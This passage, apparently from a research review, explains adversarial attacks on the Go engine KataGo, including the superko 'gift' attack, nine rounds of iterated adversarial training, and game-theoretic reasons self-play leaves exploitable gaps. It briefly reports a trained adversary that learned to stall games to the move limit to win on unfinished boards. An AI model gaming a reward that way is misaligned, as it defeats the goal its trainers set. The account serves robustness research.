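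Pelrine's failures suggest that the repair made the attack harder for people. But the bigger ring worked against a network that had trained on rings for a year, so a person who knew what kind of ring to build could still beat the repaired network.

### The gift attack

While testing the December 2023 network, Tseng and colleagues also found an attack that doesn't need a ring. KataGo gives away two stones for no benefit, which lets a dead group come back to life. This "gift adversary" won 91% of its games against KataGo at 512 visits, a level of search well above the threshold for superhuman play.

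The attack depends on superko, the rule against repeating an earlier whole-board position. In the invented position below, X marks the adversary's black stones and O marks KataGo's white stones. The bottom row is the edge of the board, the outer white stones are safe, and the dot and the other letters mark empty points.

```
O O O O O O O O O
O O O X X X X X O
O O a O b X . X O
```

Black's group is dead. It has one eye, at the dot, and can't make another. If Black plays at b, the group has only one liberty left, and White captures it by playing at the dot. White can leave the position alone, but in the gift attack it plays on:

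1. White plays at b, next to its single stone. The two stones now have one liberty, at a.
2. Black plays at a and captures both stones.
3. The new black stone at a has only one liberty, on the point between a and b. White would like to play there and capture it, but that would restore exactly the board from before step 1. Superko forbids it.
4. White has to play somewhere else. Black then fills the point between a and b, which leaves b as a second eye, and the whole group lives.

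White can escape if it can make a threat elsewhere that Black has to answer. After that exchange the board is different, so White may recapture. An attacker must therefore avoid leaving KataGo many such threats.

One sample game on *Positional adversarial training* shows how long the attack takes to prepare. By move 24, KataGo estimated its chance of winning at 98%. The adversary later placed stones that should have died in KataGo's territory. KataGo first offered two stones for capture at move 206, when this did no harm, and repeated the offer several times. At move 263 the adversary made an eye at the top of the board, which meant that another offer there would save the adversary's group. KataGo made that offer at move 344, repeated the mistake on the left side at move 366 and lost by 10.5 points.

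The mistake is strange because KataGo trained with superko rules, and one of the network's inputs marks the moves that superko currently forbids. But before the gift, the forbidden recapture is still two moves away, so that input doesn't mark it yet. Even without superko, the gift would gain nothing, since White's recapture would only repeat an earlier board position.

Wu's explanation is that the network has learned a habit that is nearly always harmless. The exact version of the superko rule makes no difference in more than 99.9% of positions. Similar shapes do come up in real games, but usually through a different order of moves, and then the sacrifice is fine.

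The invented position shows why the order matters. Suppose White's stone had been at b, with the point next to it empty. White would have to play there, because otherwise Black would play there, capture the stone at b and get a second eye. After White's move, the same two stones are on the board. Black captures them by playing at a, and White recaptures. The recapture is legal this time because it creates a new position, so Black's group stays dead. Giving up two stones is therefore right when White plays in this order and disastrous in the other order, although the stones look identical once White has played.

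Wu found that the network's raw predictions in the gift positions stayed the same when he changed the superko rule. They should have changed, because one common version of the rule forbids repeating a position only if the same player is to move. In step 3 it would be Black's turn, whereas it was White's turn before the gift, so that version would allow the recapture. This is good evidence that the network ignores the rule here, and Wu's account of how it learned to do so is a reasonable guess.

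Training on cyclic positions probably didn't cause this flaw. After the team reported it, Wu checked older KataGo networks and found that they misjudged the same kind of position. The gift adversary won no games against the 2022 network, even at four visits, but it had trained only against the December 2023 network and may not have learned how to lead the older one into such positions.

The team had started it from the early version of the original adversary that mostly won without rings, hoping to find something new. It needed another 1,697 GPU-days, which brought its total to 6% of the victim's training compute. Training games stopped after 900 moves, and the program scored the board as it stood. The adversary learned to prolong many games to this limit with ko fights, and the researchers worried that it could win on an unfinished board that it would lose if play continued. They began to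 count such games as losses, which cut the share of such games from 59% to 22%. The stalling stopped when they penalized it more heavily than any ordinary loss.

Deeper search defeats the gift attack much more easily than the cyclic one. KataGo needs to search only two or three moves past the gift to detect the loss, whereas a cyclic group can become impossible to save many moves before it is captured. The gift adversary's win rate fell sharply once KataGo had more than 1,024 visits.

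Pelrine beat the December 2023 network with a gift attack when it played without search, but he failed several times at 256 and 512 visits. He could build the right shapes, but KataGo didn't offer the stones. The team think the gift has to look better than moves elsewhere without attracting so much search that KataGo finds what follows, a balance that is hard for a person to judge.

The developers added gift positions to the training in February 2024, together with the new rings. The gift adversary then lost all 200 games against the May 2024 network at 512 visits. This result doesn't show whether a new version of the gift attack would work, because the researchers' next adversary, which used the bigger ring, exploited a different weakness.

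### Wu's assessment and the newer networks

Wu considers the repair a practical success but not a solution. He says in the Go Magic interview that KataGo now correctly judges the vast majority of the positions it used to get wrong, but that some combination of large ring and unusual surroundings will still fool it. He adds that nobody knows how to make a neural network truly reliable on rings. Go Magic published the interview on 23 March 2026, but edited it from a podcast in which the host says the attack research came out "a year or two ago", so Wu may have been talking about the networks of 2024 or 2025.

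His assessment fits the results against the adversaries, because a network can judge nearly all rings correctly and still lose most of its games to an opponent that has learned to build a ring it misjudges. The repair may be good enough for someone who uses KataGo to review ordinary games, since rings are rare in those games and KataGo now handles most of the known ones.

Nobody seems to have published an adversary trained against any KataGo network released after May 2024. Tests from that month didn't include KataGo's strongest design, the new and larger 28-block networks. Tseng and colleagues attacked an 18-block network because their software needed more work to run the 28-block design.

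KataGo has changed a lot since then. In March 2026, *About This Run* announced a strong network that an outside contributor had trained with a new optimiser, mostly on KataGo's public data. In April it announced a larger one, which the project began to use for self-play. The project moved to transformers that summer. If the share of games with rings has stayed about the same, the latest network on the site in mid-2026 had received roughly 11 times as much training on rings as the May 2023 network.

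The newer networks' higher ratings don't show whether this was enough, because they come only from games between KataGo's own networks. Finding out would require a new adversary. Adapting the last one from an older version took 293 GPU-days, and attacking the current networks would probably take more because they are larger.

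## Do repeated rounds of attack and defence make an engine robust?

Since December 2022, KataGo's developers had been adding new training positions each time researchers built a new adversary. Tseng and colleagues built this exchange into a single training procedure, which they call iterated adversarial training, to test whether enough rounds would leave no successful attacks.

### The procedure

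Write $v_n$ for the victim after round $n$ and $a_n$ for the adversary.

1. Start with $v_0$, the 2022 KataGo network, and $a_0$, the original cyclic adversary.
2. Defence: continue training $v_{n-1}$ to get $v_n$. It plays 18% of its games against a frozen copy of $a_{n-1}$ and the rest against itself. Stop when its win rate against $a_{n-1}$ levels off.
3. Attack: freeze $v_n$ and continue training $a_{n-1}$ against it by victim-play to get $a_n$. Stop when the adversary wins most of its games against a chosen amount of search, or when it reaches a compute limit.
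4. Go back to step 2, until nine rounds are complete.

No victim trained against $a_9$. Its job was to test $v_9$.

In KataGo's own repair, a few tenths of a percent of games started from positions with rings, many of them chosen by hand. Here, nearly one game in five was played in full against the adversary. Full games produce examples of rings slowly, but nobody has to understand the attack or set up positions.

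The team chose to make 18% of the training games adversary games after trial runs. A self-play game supplies training moves from both sides, while a game against the adversary supplies them only from the victim's side. The 82% of games that were self-play therefore provided about 90% of the move data. When self-play supplied 80% of the data or less, the network often became much weaker at ordinary Go. At 95% or more, it took longer to learn to beat the adversary.

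The stopping rules were looser in practice than in the outline. For each defence, the team picked the final network by hand, preferring one whose neighbours in the training run also had high win rates. They had no consistent rule for the attacks. They stopped the first two when the adversary reached victims with 1,024 visits, because games at that depth were slow to generate, and the third when the adversary won 75% of its training games at 256 visits. From the sixth round on, they no longer expected to reach deep search and planned for roughly 250 million training steps, though they ran the ninth attack for longer.

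| Round | Defence (GPU-days) | Attack (GPU-days) | Deepest victim search in the attack's training | What the adversary built |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 61 | 238 | 1,024 | small living group inside a ring that has an eye |
| 2 | 16 | 439 | 1,024 | very large group inside |
| 3 | 10 | 273 | 256 | smaller ring, closer to the centre |
| 4 | 8 | 1,195 | 256 | small group inside, ring closer still to the centre |
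| 5 | 12 | 862 | 32 | small group inside a larger ring |
| 6 | 38 | 304 | 16 | much the same as in round 5 |
| 7 | 20 | 491 | 64 | inside group with kos, usually two or three |
| 8 | 32 | 308 | 16 | inside group with kos, usually one |
| 9 | 85 | 1,005 | 512 | four-stone diamond inside a square ring |

### The attacks it trained against

Every victim quickly learned to beat the adversary it was training against, winning more than 95% of games when it used 256 visits. The project's home page, *Adversarial policies in Go*, says the one positive signal from the work on defences was that stopping any fixed attack was quick and easy. In the first round, the win rate levelled off after 14 of the 61 GPU-days, and the team kept training only because they hoped to reach 100%.

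Repeated rounds of attack and defence rarely made the engine robust. The adversaries play a weak, degenerate strategy, so a superhuman engine that has practised against one should win every time. At 4 visits the victims stayed vulnerable throughout, and at 16 they still lost a significant share of games. The ninth defence had the longest training run, but its win rate at 300 visits stayed around 97% throughout. More training helped when there was less search, raising the win rate at 8 visits from 49% to 74%.

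With at least 16 visits, each victim could usually beat the adversaries from all earlier rounds as well. This was probably partly luck, because the pool of recent games used for training happened to be large enough to hold all the games from earlier defences. An engine trained with a smaller pool might become vulnerable to old attacks again as it learned to resist new ones.

### The ninth adversary

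The final victim, $v_9$, still lost many games to the next adversary in the sequence, $a_9$. The adversary won 59% of games when $v_9$ used 4,096 visits and 42% when $v_9$ used 65,536, although $a_9$ had never trained against a victim using more than 512.

The introduction to the published paper gives a 90% success rate for this attack but no visit count. The figure must come from a shallower search than 4,096 visits, since the adversary's win rate falls as the victim searches more. The search was probably 512 visits, the setting at the end of the adversary's training and the one at which Tseng and colleagues report several other headline results. For an engine with time to search deeply, 59% and 42% are the relevant figures.

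*Iterated adversarial training*, a page on the project's website, describes a game that $v_9$ lost at 65,536 visits. The adversary finished a four-stone diamond near the centre at move 39 and let the victim surround it with a ring, which was closed by move 80. The adversary then slowly enclosed the ring while letting it grow, and completed the enclosure at move 193. By then the victim could not save the ring, but the adversary did not capture it until move 231.

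Counted from the original adversary's first game, training the last attack took 7,337 GPU-days, or 26% of the 28,296 used to produce $v_9$. Both totals include the eight earlier adversaries, because the defence had to produce them and the last attack was built on them. An outsider would not have these adversaries to start from or the intermediate victims to train against. The result shows that $v_9$ has a weakness that deep search doesn't cover, but it is a poor guide to how much compute someone else would need to find that weakness.

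### Two adversaries from outside the sequence

To imitate an outsider, the team trained two more adversaries against $v_9$ without using any of the earlier victims or their opponents.

| Adversary | Total training (GPU-days) | Share of $v_9$'s training | Win rate at 512 visits | Win rate at 4,096 visits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atari adversary | 1,401 | 5% | 81% | 4% |
| Stall adversary | 2,434 | 9% | 91% | 5% |

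At 512 visits, $v_9$ is still far stronger than any human, so both attacks succeed against a superhuman engine. Both rarely succeed when it uses eight times as many visits.

The adversaries can win with less search than their victim, although they normally use 600 visits against its 512. When the team cut the stall adversary's search to 64 visits, it won as often as before. The atari adversary still won 13% of its games with no search at all, picking its moves without looking ahead.

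The atari adversary started from the early version of the original adversary that mostly captured large groups without rings. Its training against $v_9$ led it to rings anyway. It leaves many of its own stones in atari, where the victim could capture them at once, and gets the victim to build its ring out of bamboo joints. A bamboo joint looks like this:

```
O . O
O . O
```

If Black plays on one of the dots, White plays on the other and the two pairs stay connected, so the shape is strong in normal play. But the exchange fills two of White's liberties. Suppose a white ring has three liberties left, two in a joint and one elsewhere. Black plays in the joint with a stone that White can't capture, White connects, and Black fills the last liberty and captures the whole ring.

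In a game on the project's page, the first joint appeared at move 24 and the ring by move 102. The adversary spent more than a hundred moves enclosing the ring, then began threatening to split its joints at move 217. The victim connected at moves 218 and 220, losing liberties each time. It made its fatal mistake at move 222, when it could have saved the ring by capturing one of the stones in atari, and lost the whole ring on the next move.

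The stall adversary was trained from the finished original adversary, which took only 211 more GPU-days. It passes several times at the start of the game, and in one example made its first real move at move 9. When it does this as Black, the victim could pass too and win at once through komi, but one of KataGo's default settings prevents that. Changing the setting defeats this adversary when it plays Black. The team expect that training against the changed setting would have produced another cyclic attack.

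Nobody knows what the passes achieve. They may create boards with an unusual number of stones for that stage of the game, or they may help the adversary build the long groups it tends to form near the edge. Those groups seem useful later because they leave moves elsewhere worth a few points. In the example, the victim played many such moves on the left while the adversary tightened the enclosure. At move 232, the victim could still have saved the ring by attacking a black group in the corner. It played at the top instead, and the adversary did not capture the stones until move 341.

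### Why small changes in shape mattered

A human player who can defend against one of these rings can almost certainly defend against all of them, whether the inside group is a diamond or contains two kos.

The rings differed in how they formed as well as in shape. Most adversaries build the inside group early and let the victim take the territory around it. In rounds 4 to 6, the adversary first claimed territory of its own, with the future inside group at its edge. The victim then invaded and cut that group off, which closed the ring. In both cases, a person would still have to check at the end which group runs out of liberties first.

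If the victims had learned to make this check, a new shape should not have made the attack work again. Tseng and colleagues conclude that what the networks learned doesn't carry over smoothly from one variation to the next. The training does little to push them further, because each adversary favours one kind of ring. A victim can win nearly all of its training games by recognising that kind, and it gets the same reward as it would for counting correctly.

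However, some of the robustness from this training does transfer to unseen adversaries, and *Beyond the Board* goes too far when it says that it doesn't. The adversary that had beaten KataGo's December 2023 network 65% of the time at 4,096 visits won only 5% of its games against $v_9$, which had never trained against it. The victims improved against this adversary over the first four rounds and then stopped improving. But an attacker who can retrain needs only one kind of ring that the training doesn't cover.

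The transfer in the other direction is less encouraging. $a_9$ won 66% of its games against the December 2023 network at 256 visits and 36% at 4,096, without any training against that network. So two different defences, one trained with hand-picked positions and the other with nine trained opponents, failed to protect against some of the same cyclic groups.

### Is attack or defence cheaper?

Over the nine rounds, defence took 282 GPU-days and attack took 5,114, about 18 times as much. The ratio depends on how two of the attacks are counted. The team think they wasted 420 GPU-days of the fourth attack on an unhelpful early opponent, and leaving those out would lower the ratio to about 17. They counted the first attack as 238 GPU-days, an estimate of what it would have taken with better settings, but it took 703. Using the actual figure would raise the ratio to about 20.

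The 18-to-1 ratio of attack to defence computing favours developers if someone else finds the attacks, since a developer could respond to a new adversary with about 31 GPU-days of computing on average. A developer who wants to close the gaps before release has to find the attacks as well, while an attacker can stop after one success. At the same averages, a hundred rounds would take about 57,000 GPU-days of attack and 3,000 of defence. The attacks alone would take more computing than all of KataGo's training up to May 2024.

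The victim may also have learned very little from some of the nine rounds. The adversaries of rounds 5, 6 and 8 performed badly once their victims had 16 visits or more. This was probably because they kept refining the first trick that somewhat worked, and two of them also had short training runs. Unusually robust victims are a less likely explanation, since $a_9$ later beat all of them even at 4,096 visits. The team were unsure how much a victim gains from practising against such weak opponents.

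*Beyond the Board* reports that new attacks on the defended engines needed more compute than attacks on the undefended KataGo. This seems right for attacks against deep search. The original adversary needed 2,223 GPU-days to win 97% of its games at 4,096 visits, and neither outside adversary came close to that result. Extending the atari adversary's success from 256 visits to 1,024 took slightly more than four times the compute, whereas the original adversary had quickly begun to succeed against deeper searches.

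Nine rounds of defence do not appear to have increased the compute needed to beat the engine when it uses shallow search. After 500 GPU-days of training, the atari adversary was winning over 60% of its games against $v_9$ at 256 visits, which took less compute than the original adversary needed to do the same against the undefended network. The comparison isn't quite fair, because the newer run played more of its games on full-sized boards and the team had learned from the earlier one.

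It is still uncertain how safe $v_9$ is at 4,096 visits against an outside adversary. Both outside adversaries had stopped improving when the team ended their training, which suggests they had hit a real barrier. But the original adversary had also seemed stuck before its win rate jumped, and $a_9$ shows that $v_9$ has a weakness to exploit.

No one can yet predict which attacks will survive deep search. The adversary with the bigger ring, which beat KataGo's May 2024 network, and the stall adversary both started from late versions of earlier attackers and trained only up to 512 visits. The bigger-ring adversary kept winning at 65,536 visits, but the stall adversary's win rate collapsed at 4,096. The starting point clearly matters in some cases. When the team started an adversary from the 2022 KataGo network itself, the adversary's win rate against that network stayed flat for 50 million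 training steps.

### The price in ordinary strength

The defence made KataGo slightly worse at normal Go. With 4,096 visits each, the undefended 2022 network won 66% of its games against $v_9$. Tseng and colleagues estimate the gap at 107 Elo points, which corresponds to an expected score of about 65%, close to the 66% observed.

This drop in rating would matter in a tournament between engines but hardly to a human opponent, because $v_9$ is still rated at about 5,017, more than 1,100 points above the highest human rating on record. It would have been a small loss if the engine had become completely robust.

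It is also unclear how much of the loss the attack games caused. During the defence runs the team simplified KataGo's self-play, using a single ruleset and turning off handicap games, random changes to komi and several other features that normally add variety. The attack games and the simplified self-play could each have weakened the engine. The trial runs show that too many attack games are harmful, at least in a training run of this length. Robustness in Go need not reduce strength, so the 107-point loss is specific to this method and might shrink with a larger network or longer training.

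### What the researchers would try next

Since any fixed attack is easy to stop, Tseng and colleagues think that training against a large enough collection of attacks might make a Go engine fully robust. They propose finding attack methods that produce many different adversaries with much less compute, and making the victim learn more from each attack so that it needs fewer. The nine rounds suggest that learning more from each attack matters at least as much, because a victim that learned only one kind of ring at a time would need an enormous collection.

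One technique they mention is latent adversarial training, which looks for failures inside the network instead of on the board. Split the network into early layers $h$, which turn a position $x$ into internal numbers, and later layers $g$, which turn those numbers into an answer. Training then solves

$$\min_{\theta}\ \max_{\lVert\delta\rVert\le\varepsilon}\ L\big(g_\theta(h_\theta(x)+\delta),\,y\big)$$

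Here $\theta$ is the network's parameters, $y$ is the correct answer and $L$ measures the error. The inner step finds the small disturbance $\delta$ that increases the error most, and the outer step trains the network to answer correctly despite it. Finding such a disturbance takes a few calculations, whereas an adversary must play many thousands of games before it can lead a victim into a new ring. The hope is that some disturbances resemble the internal effects of rings that no adversary has built yet.

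In Go, a single stone can decide a game, so a disturbance inside the network may represent a position in which $y$ is no longer the correct answer. Training the network to ignore such a disturbance would teach it a mistake. The team did not test the technique on KataGo, so whether it would help with cyclic groups is unknown.

They also suggest other forms of multi-agent training, in which an engine trains against other opponents as well as copies of itself, and defences that keep learning while the engine is in use. Every attack described so far relied on the victim engine staying fixed. An engine that updated itself while an adversary practised against it might be able to keep up, since each round of defence takes little compute.

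Such a defence would suit an engine that runs on a company's own servers, where the operator sees every game and can retrain the engine. It would do much less for KataGo, whose networks anyone can download. An attacker could train in private against a fixed copy and bring only the finished attack to the live engine. The engine would then have to lose some games to the attack before it could learn from them.

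## Why does self-play with a clear win signal leave such gaps?

After all of these repairs, KataGo still learned from wins and losses under fixed rules, and it still lost cyclic groups. Idealised self-play provably ends in a strategy that no opponent can exploit, but KataGo's training differs from that ideal in several ways, and those differences explain most of this weakness.

### Game value and exploitability

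Count a win as 1 and a loss as 0. In a two-player zero-sum game, whatever one player gains, the other loses. Write $v_1(\pi_1,\pi_2)$ for player 1's average result when the players use strategies $\pi_1$ and $\pi_2$. The value of the game for player 1 is the result she can guarantee against a perfect opponent:

$$v_1^* = \max_{\pi_1}\Bigl[\,\min_{\pi_2}\, v_1(\pi_1,\pi_2)\Bigr]$$

Exploitability is a fixed player's shortfall from this value against the opponent best suited to beat it, averaged over the two roles:

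$$\text{expl}(\pi)=\frac{1}{2}\sum_{i=1}^{2}\Bigl(v_i^*-\min_{\pi'} v_i(\pi,\pi')\Bigr)$$

Since the 6.5-point komi rules out ties, one colour always wins under perfect play. Nobody knows which colour that is on a full board, but its value is 1 and the other's is 0, so the two average one half. With balanced colours, KataGo's 2.7% win rate against the cyclic adversary at 4,096 visits means its exploitability is at least $0.5-0.027=0.473$, out of a maximum of 0.5.

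An exploitability near 0.5 is not surprising on its own. If an engine always plays the same move in the same position, playing the colour that loses under perfect play can't add to its exploitability, because even a perfect player would lose to the best opponent. With the other colour, the engine either beats every possible opponent, which makes its exploitability exactly 0, or loses to at least one, which makes it exactly 0.5. *Approximate Exploitability* similarly notes that a strong chess program that loses to one particularly clever line is as exploitable as one that always resigns.

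Wang and colleagues assumed that KataGo had weak spots, because perfect play is out of reach in a game as complex as Go, but they expected them to be hard to find. *Approximate Exploitability* proposes judging strong programs by how hard their weak spots are to find, for example by how much training an attacker needs. The GPU-day figures for the Go attacks also measure this difficulty.

### What the theorems require

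One of the oldest convergence results concerns fictitious play, a method from 1951. In each round, the learner computes a best response to the average of all its earlier strategies. Rudolph, Lichtlé and colleagues (2025) state in *Reevaluating Policy Gradient Methods for Imperfect-Information Games* that the exploitability of this average is guaranteed to fall to zero as the rounds continue.

Rock-paper-scissors shows why the average matters. A learner that only tries to beat its latest self goes from rock to paper to scissors and back to rock, and each of these strategies loses every game to an opponent who knows it. Fictitious play also keeps changing its move, but it responds to all past moves, and the mix of those moves approaches a third of each, which nobody can exploit.

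Go doesn't need such mixing. Both players see the whole board and move in turn, and in games like this an optimal player can be deterministic, as Perolat, de Vylder and colleagues (2022) note in *Mastering the Game of Stratego with Model-Free Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*. The rules settle the result of every finished game, so a program can learn through self-play to judge positions one move from the end correctly, then those two moves from the end, and so on back to the empty board. A program with a separate table entry for every position would eventually play perfectly if it kept visiting all of them.

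Tree search has a similar guarantee. In KataGo's search formula, the bonus for a neglected move grows with the square root of the total number of visits, $N$. However low the policy head's probability $P$ for a move, the bonus eventually outweighs any difference in value, so the search keeps returning to every move. A move that is worse by a gap $\Delta$ receives roughly $1.1\,P\sqrt{N}/\Delta$ visits, a share of the total that shrinks toward zero as $N$ grows. Since every game ends, the averages converge to the correct values, from the end of the game backwards.

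The search can take a very long time to try a move that the policy head rates as unlikely. If the policy head gives a saving move a probability of one in 10,000, and the search provisionally values it at 0.5 below the best alternative, the move gets its first visit after about 21 million visits. The search may have to find several such moves in a row.

KataGo's training and play break the conditions of these results in six ways:

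- Fictitious play computes an exact best response in every round, while KataGo's training makes small adjustments to one network.
- KataGo plays against its current self instead of the average of all its past strategies.
- The guarantee for fictitious play covers that average, but developers release a single network.
- A table-based learner has to visit every position again and again, and Go has far too many positions for that.
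- A table has a separate entry for each position. A network uses the same parameters for all of them, so its judgement of a new position depends on what it learned from others.
- The search stops after a limited number of visits and relies on the network for everything beyond.

For rings, the last three matter most, because they concern positions the network has rarely met.

Researchers still describe self-play as a natural route to robustness. In *Robust and Diverse Multi-Agent Learning via Rational Policy Gradient*, Lauffer, Shah and colleagues (2025) write that self-play in zero-sum games keeps encouraging agents to find new attacks, which makes them more robust. Two of the paper's co-authors, Michael Dennis and Stuart Russell, had worked on the attack on KataGo. The remark is background in a paper about cooperative games, and it fairly describes a tendency, since self-play does remove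 weaknesses that are easy to stumble on.

### How an average hides a ring

Suppose that 0.1% of training positions contain a large ring, and that the value head's estimate there is wrong by 0.9, say 95% where the correct figure is 5%. If its estimates are perfect everywhere else, its average squared error is

$$0.001\times 0.9^2=0.00081$$

If a value head is off by 0.9 in the one position in a thousand that contains a ring, and exact everywhere else, its mean squared error is 0.00081. A value head that is off by 0.03 in every position has a slightly larger mean squared error, 0.0009. But when an opponent steers every game into a ring, the first head's squared error in those positions is $0.9^2=0.81$, a thousand times its average. Training weights each position by how often self-play reaches it, but an adversary can deliberately seek out the positions that self-play rarely reaches.

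The figure of 0.1% is probably too high, since rings seem to have been much rarer than that before the first repair. If they occurred in one position in 100,000, the average error would be 0.0000081, but the adversary would still face an error of 0.81.

Training compares the engine's estimates with the results of games between two copies of the same engine, not with the results under correct play. Suppose a black ring can be captured with good play, but White also misjudges it and captures it in only five games out of 100. Black wins the other 95. An estimate of 95% for Black then matches the self-play results, and training has no error to correct. Against an opponent who always captures the ring, the right estimate would be close to zero.

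The policy head doesn't help, because it learns from the search's visits, and the search relies on the same value head. If the value head rates every line as a win for Black, little steers White's search toward the capturing moves. The random noise in self-play can make White try one odd move, but a capture usually takes several. Starting games in the middle of an attack worked as well as it did because the capture was then close enough for the search to find, and the results could correct the value head's estimates.

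Tseng and colleagues similarly suggest that playing only against an opponent of identical strength and reasoning may discourage exploration, so that the engine settles on a way of judging groups that fails when they form rings. KataGo's custom starting positions help only with the kinds of position that someone thought to include.

The AlphaZero replica in *Approximate Exploitability* shows the same problem in another engine. The attacker let the board almost fill up before both sides passed, then won under computer scoring. The team's best guess was that the replica had seen such boards only at the very start of training and had forgotten that they were losing positions. Its value head predicted a certain win after a pass. In one case, more search lowered this estimate from 1.0 to 0.23, but the search had already visited the passing move so many times that the replica still passed.

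The same method failed against the team's chess program once that program had trained for 100,000 steps or more. The team thought this was because the attacker had never won a game and so had nothing to learn from. They did not take the failure as proof that the program was robust.

### Wrong reward, thin coverage or a rule that is hard to learn

A gap like this can have three causes. The reward may score the wrong thing. The reward may be right, but training may include too few situations that reveal the mistake. Or the network may not readily learn the right rule, even from plenty of examples. Developers would address the first by changing the reward, the second by changing the training games, and the third by changing how the network learns.

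Limited training coverage explains the pass attack better than a wrong reward does. Self-play under the ruleset used in those games was fairly rare, and an early pass seldom led to a loss. KataGo would have won the games by human rules, but the reward matched the rules the network was given, and the value head still predicted the wrong result. The scoring rule can't be very hard to learn, since the adversary's smaller network learned it, at least for the kind of board this adversary produces.

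The gift adversary's stalling is a clearer case of a wrong reward. At first, its training rewarded being ahead on an unfinished board rather than winning the game.

A wrong reward is easy to rule out as the cause of the cyclic weakness, because losing the ring loses the game under any rules, and the score term in KataGo's objective also penalises it. It is harder to tell whether self-play produced too few rings to learn from or the rule itself is hard to learn. The fact that rings are rare and the first repair worked quickly suggests too few examples. But the networks still lost to rings of a new shape after both kinds of adversarial training, which suggests they had not learned a general rule.

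This could still be a lack of coverage, because rings vary so much and training had included only some kinds. But a person needs only one explanation and perhaps a few examples, so a network that needs separate practice with each kind has not learned the simple rule. Wu's idea that liberties are counted round the loop more than once would explain why the rule is hard for a convolutional network to learn, though a transformer lost rings too. Most plausibly, the mistake survived self-play because coverage was thin, and it is so hard to remove because a general rule is difficult to learn.

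Thin training coverage fits the gift attack best. If Wu is right that the habit is nearly always harmless, training seldom corrects it. The reward doesn't seem to be at fault, because although the gift does damage only under some versions of superko, the reward matched the version in force. The rule doesn't seem especially hard to learn either, since the network only has to detect that the recapture would restore the current board. But nobody has trained a second gift adversary against the repaired network, so the rule could still be hard to learn.

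### Strategies that beat each other in a circle

The adversary beats KataGo, KataGo beats amateurs, and amateurs beat the adversary. Balduzzi, Garnelo and colleagues (2019), in *Open-ended Learning in Symmetric Zero-sum Games*, provide a way to measure how much of a set of results consists of such circles. In a purely transitive game, each player $v$ has a rating $f(v)$, and the difference in ratings determines the result $\phi$ between two players:

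$$\phi(v,w)=f(v)-f(w)$$

In a purely cyclic game, every player's advantages and disadvantages cancel out on average. The paper proves that any game in this framework is the sum of a transitive part and a cyclic part.

The table applies this to the Go circle. The first win rate comes from the experiments, and the other two are assumptions. A win rate $p$ has log-odds $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$. Each player's rating is its average log-odds against all three players, counting 0 against itself.

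| Pairing | Win rate | Log-odds | Difference in ratings | Cyclic part |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversary beats KataGo | 97.3% | 3.6 | −1.4 | 5.0 |
| KataGo beats amateur | 99.9% | 6.9 | 1.9 | 5.0 |
| Amateur beats adversary | 99% | 4.6 | −0.4 | 5.0 |

Based on ratings alone, KataGo would beat the adversary about 81% of the time. The cyclic part is far larger than any of the rating differences, so general strength explains very little of the results among these three players.

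Balduzzi and colleagues point out that self-play relies on the game being transitive. Training counts each version's win over the previous one as progress against every opponent. They also warn that a strategy that seems inferior may be part of a cycle in which some strategies haven't been discovered. Someone who had seen only rock and paper would conclude that rock was worse. Giving away most of the board to build a trap likewise looked like bad Go until someone tried it against an engine that was vulnerable to it.

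*Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops* (Czarnecki, Gidel and colleagues, 2020) compares games such as Go to a spinning top. Height represents general strength, and width represents how many strategies beat each other in circles at that strength. The top is wide in the middle and narrow at the tip, so there was reason to expect these circles to matter less as players improve and to fade at KataGo's level.

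"Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops" proves that Go has enormous circles of strategies, in which each strategy beats the next and the last beats the first. Each player first fills her own half of the board, 180 points, in an order that encodes a number of about 1,000 bits identifying her strategy. Once both players know both numbers, they look up the winner in a fixed table, and the loser resigns. The table can contain any pattern of results, including a circle of $2^{1000}$ strategies. Nobody who wants to win plays like this, so these circles belong in the wide middle of the spinning top, among strategies of moderate skill.

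The evidence is weaker that circular results, where A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, become rarer among the strongest players. The team found this pattern by comparing about 1,000 search programs per game, with different search depths and random seeds. But for Go they used a 3×3 board, which has no room for a large ring of stones, and none of the programs had been trained to exploit another.

Wang and colleagues present their attack as conflicting with this picture, because KataGo is far stronger than any human and still belongs to a circle. The conflict is only partial, since KataGo may be much further from perfect play than its rating suggests, in which case the narrow part starts higher up. The general theorem also ranks whole clusters of strategies, so a single weak strategy can beat a strong one without contradicting it. Czarnecki and colleagues warned that training an agent to beat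 particular opponents can produce very weak strategies that beat them, and that circles may be a bigger problem for algorithms than for people.

The Go results undermine the practical conclusion that developers can worry less about circles once an engine is strong. KataGo is part of this circle because self-play did not correct some of its errors. A perfect player would not be part of it, since it would never lose from a winning position.

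### Keeping the reward but changing the opponents

Several methods keep the win signal and give the learner other opponents besides its current self. The most general is policy-space response oracles, or PSRO, which builds up a population of agents:

1. Play the agents in the population against each other and record the results in a table.
2. Calculate from the table a mix of agents that no member of the population can beat on average.
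3. Train a new agent to beat that mix.
4. Add the new agent to the population and repeat.

With exact best responses, this procedure provably converges to an unexploitable mix. But every round requires solving a reinforcement learning problem, and the number of rounds can be very large. Until the process converges, the mix is safe only against the agents already in the population.

The evidence on exploitability comes from small games and is mixed. Balduzzi and colleagues found that versions of PSRO greatly outperformed self-play in Colonel Blotto, a game of dividing limited resources in which many strategies beat one another in circles. *Self-Play PSRO* (2022) tested a later variant on small games, such as a simplified poker with 9,457 states, and on tables of results between agents for larger games, including StarCraft II.

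Rudolph and colleagues ran a much larger comparison. They wrote programs that calculate exploitability exactly in five games with hidden information, such as tic-tac-toe in which players can't see each other's moves, and did 7,000 training runs. PSRO mostly did poorly. Ordinary policy-gradient methods had the lowest exploitability. These methods train by self-play and make moves that led to good results more likely, with a bonus for varied play and a limit on how fast play changes. The team tested only the original form of PSRO, fixed the training length at ten million steps, and cautioned that other settings might have done better. Their games also differ greatly from Go because they have hidden information, which makes mixing necessary.

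AlphaStar, DeepMind's StarCraft II program, trained its main agents in a league with exploiters, agents meant to find weaknesses in the others. Victim-play against KataGo is similar, except that AlphaStar's main agents kept learning while KataGo stayed fixed. AlphaStar reached Grandmaster level, but that rank measures its strength against people trying to play well. StarCraft II is far too large to calculate AlphaStar's exploitability exactly.

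DeepNash, which Perolat and colleagues built for the board game Stratego, changes the learning process instead of adding a population. Players in Stratego can't see the identity of each other's pieces, so naive self-play can go round in circles. DeepNash adds a penalty for moving away from a reference strategy $\pi_{\text{reg}}$. In the basic version, if players $i$ and $-i$ choose actions $a^i$ and $a^{-i}$, player $i$'s modified reward is

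$$r^i-\eta\log\frac{\pi^i(a^i)}{\pi^i_{\text{reg}}(a^i)}+\eta\log\frac{\pi^{-i}(a^{-i})}{\pi^{-i}_{\text{reg}}(a^{-i})}$$

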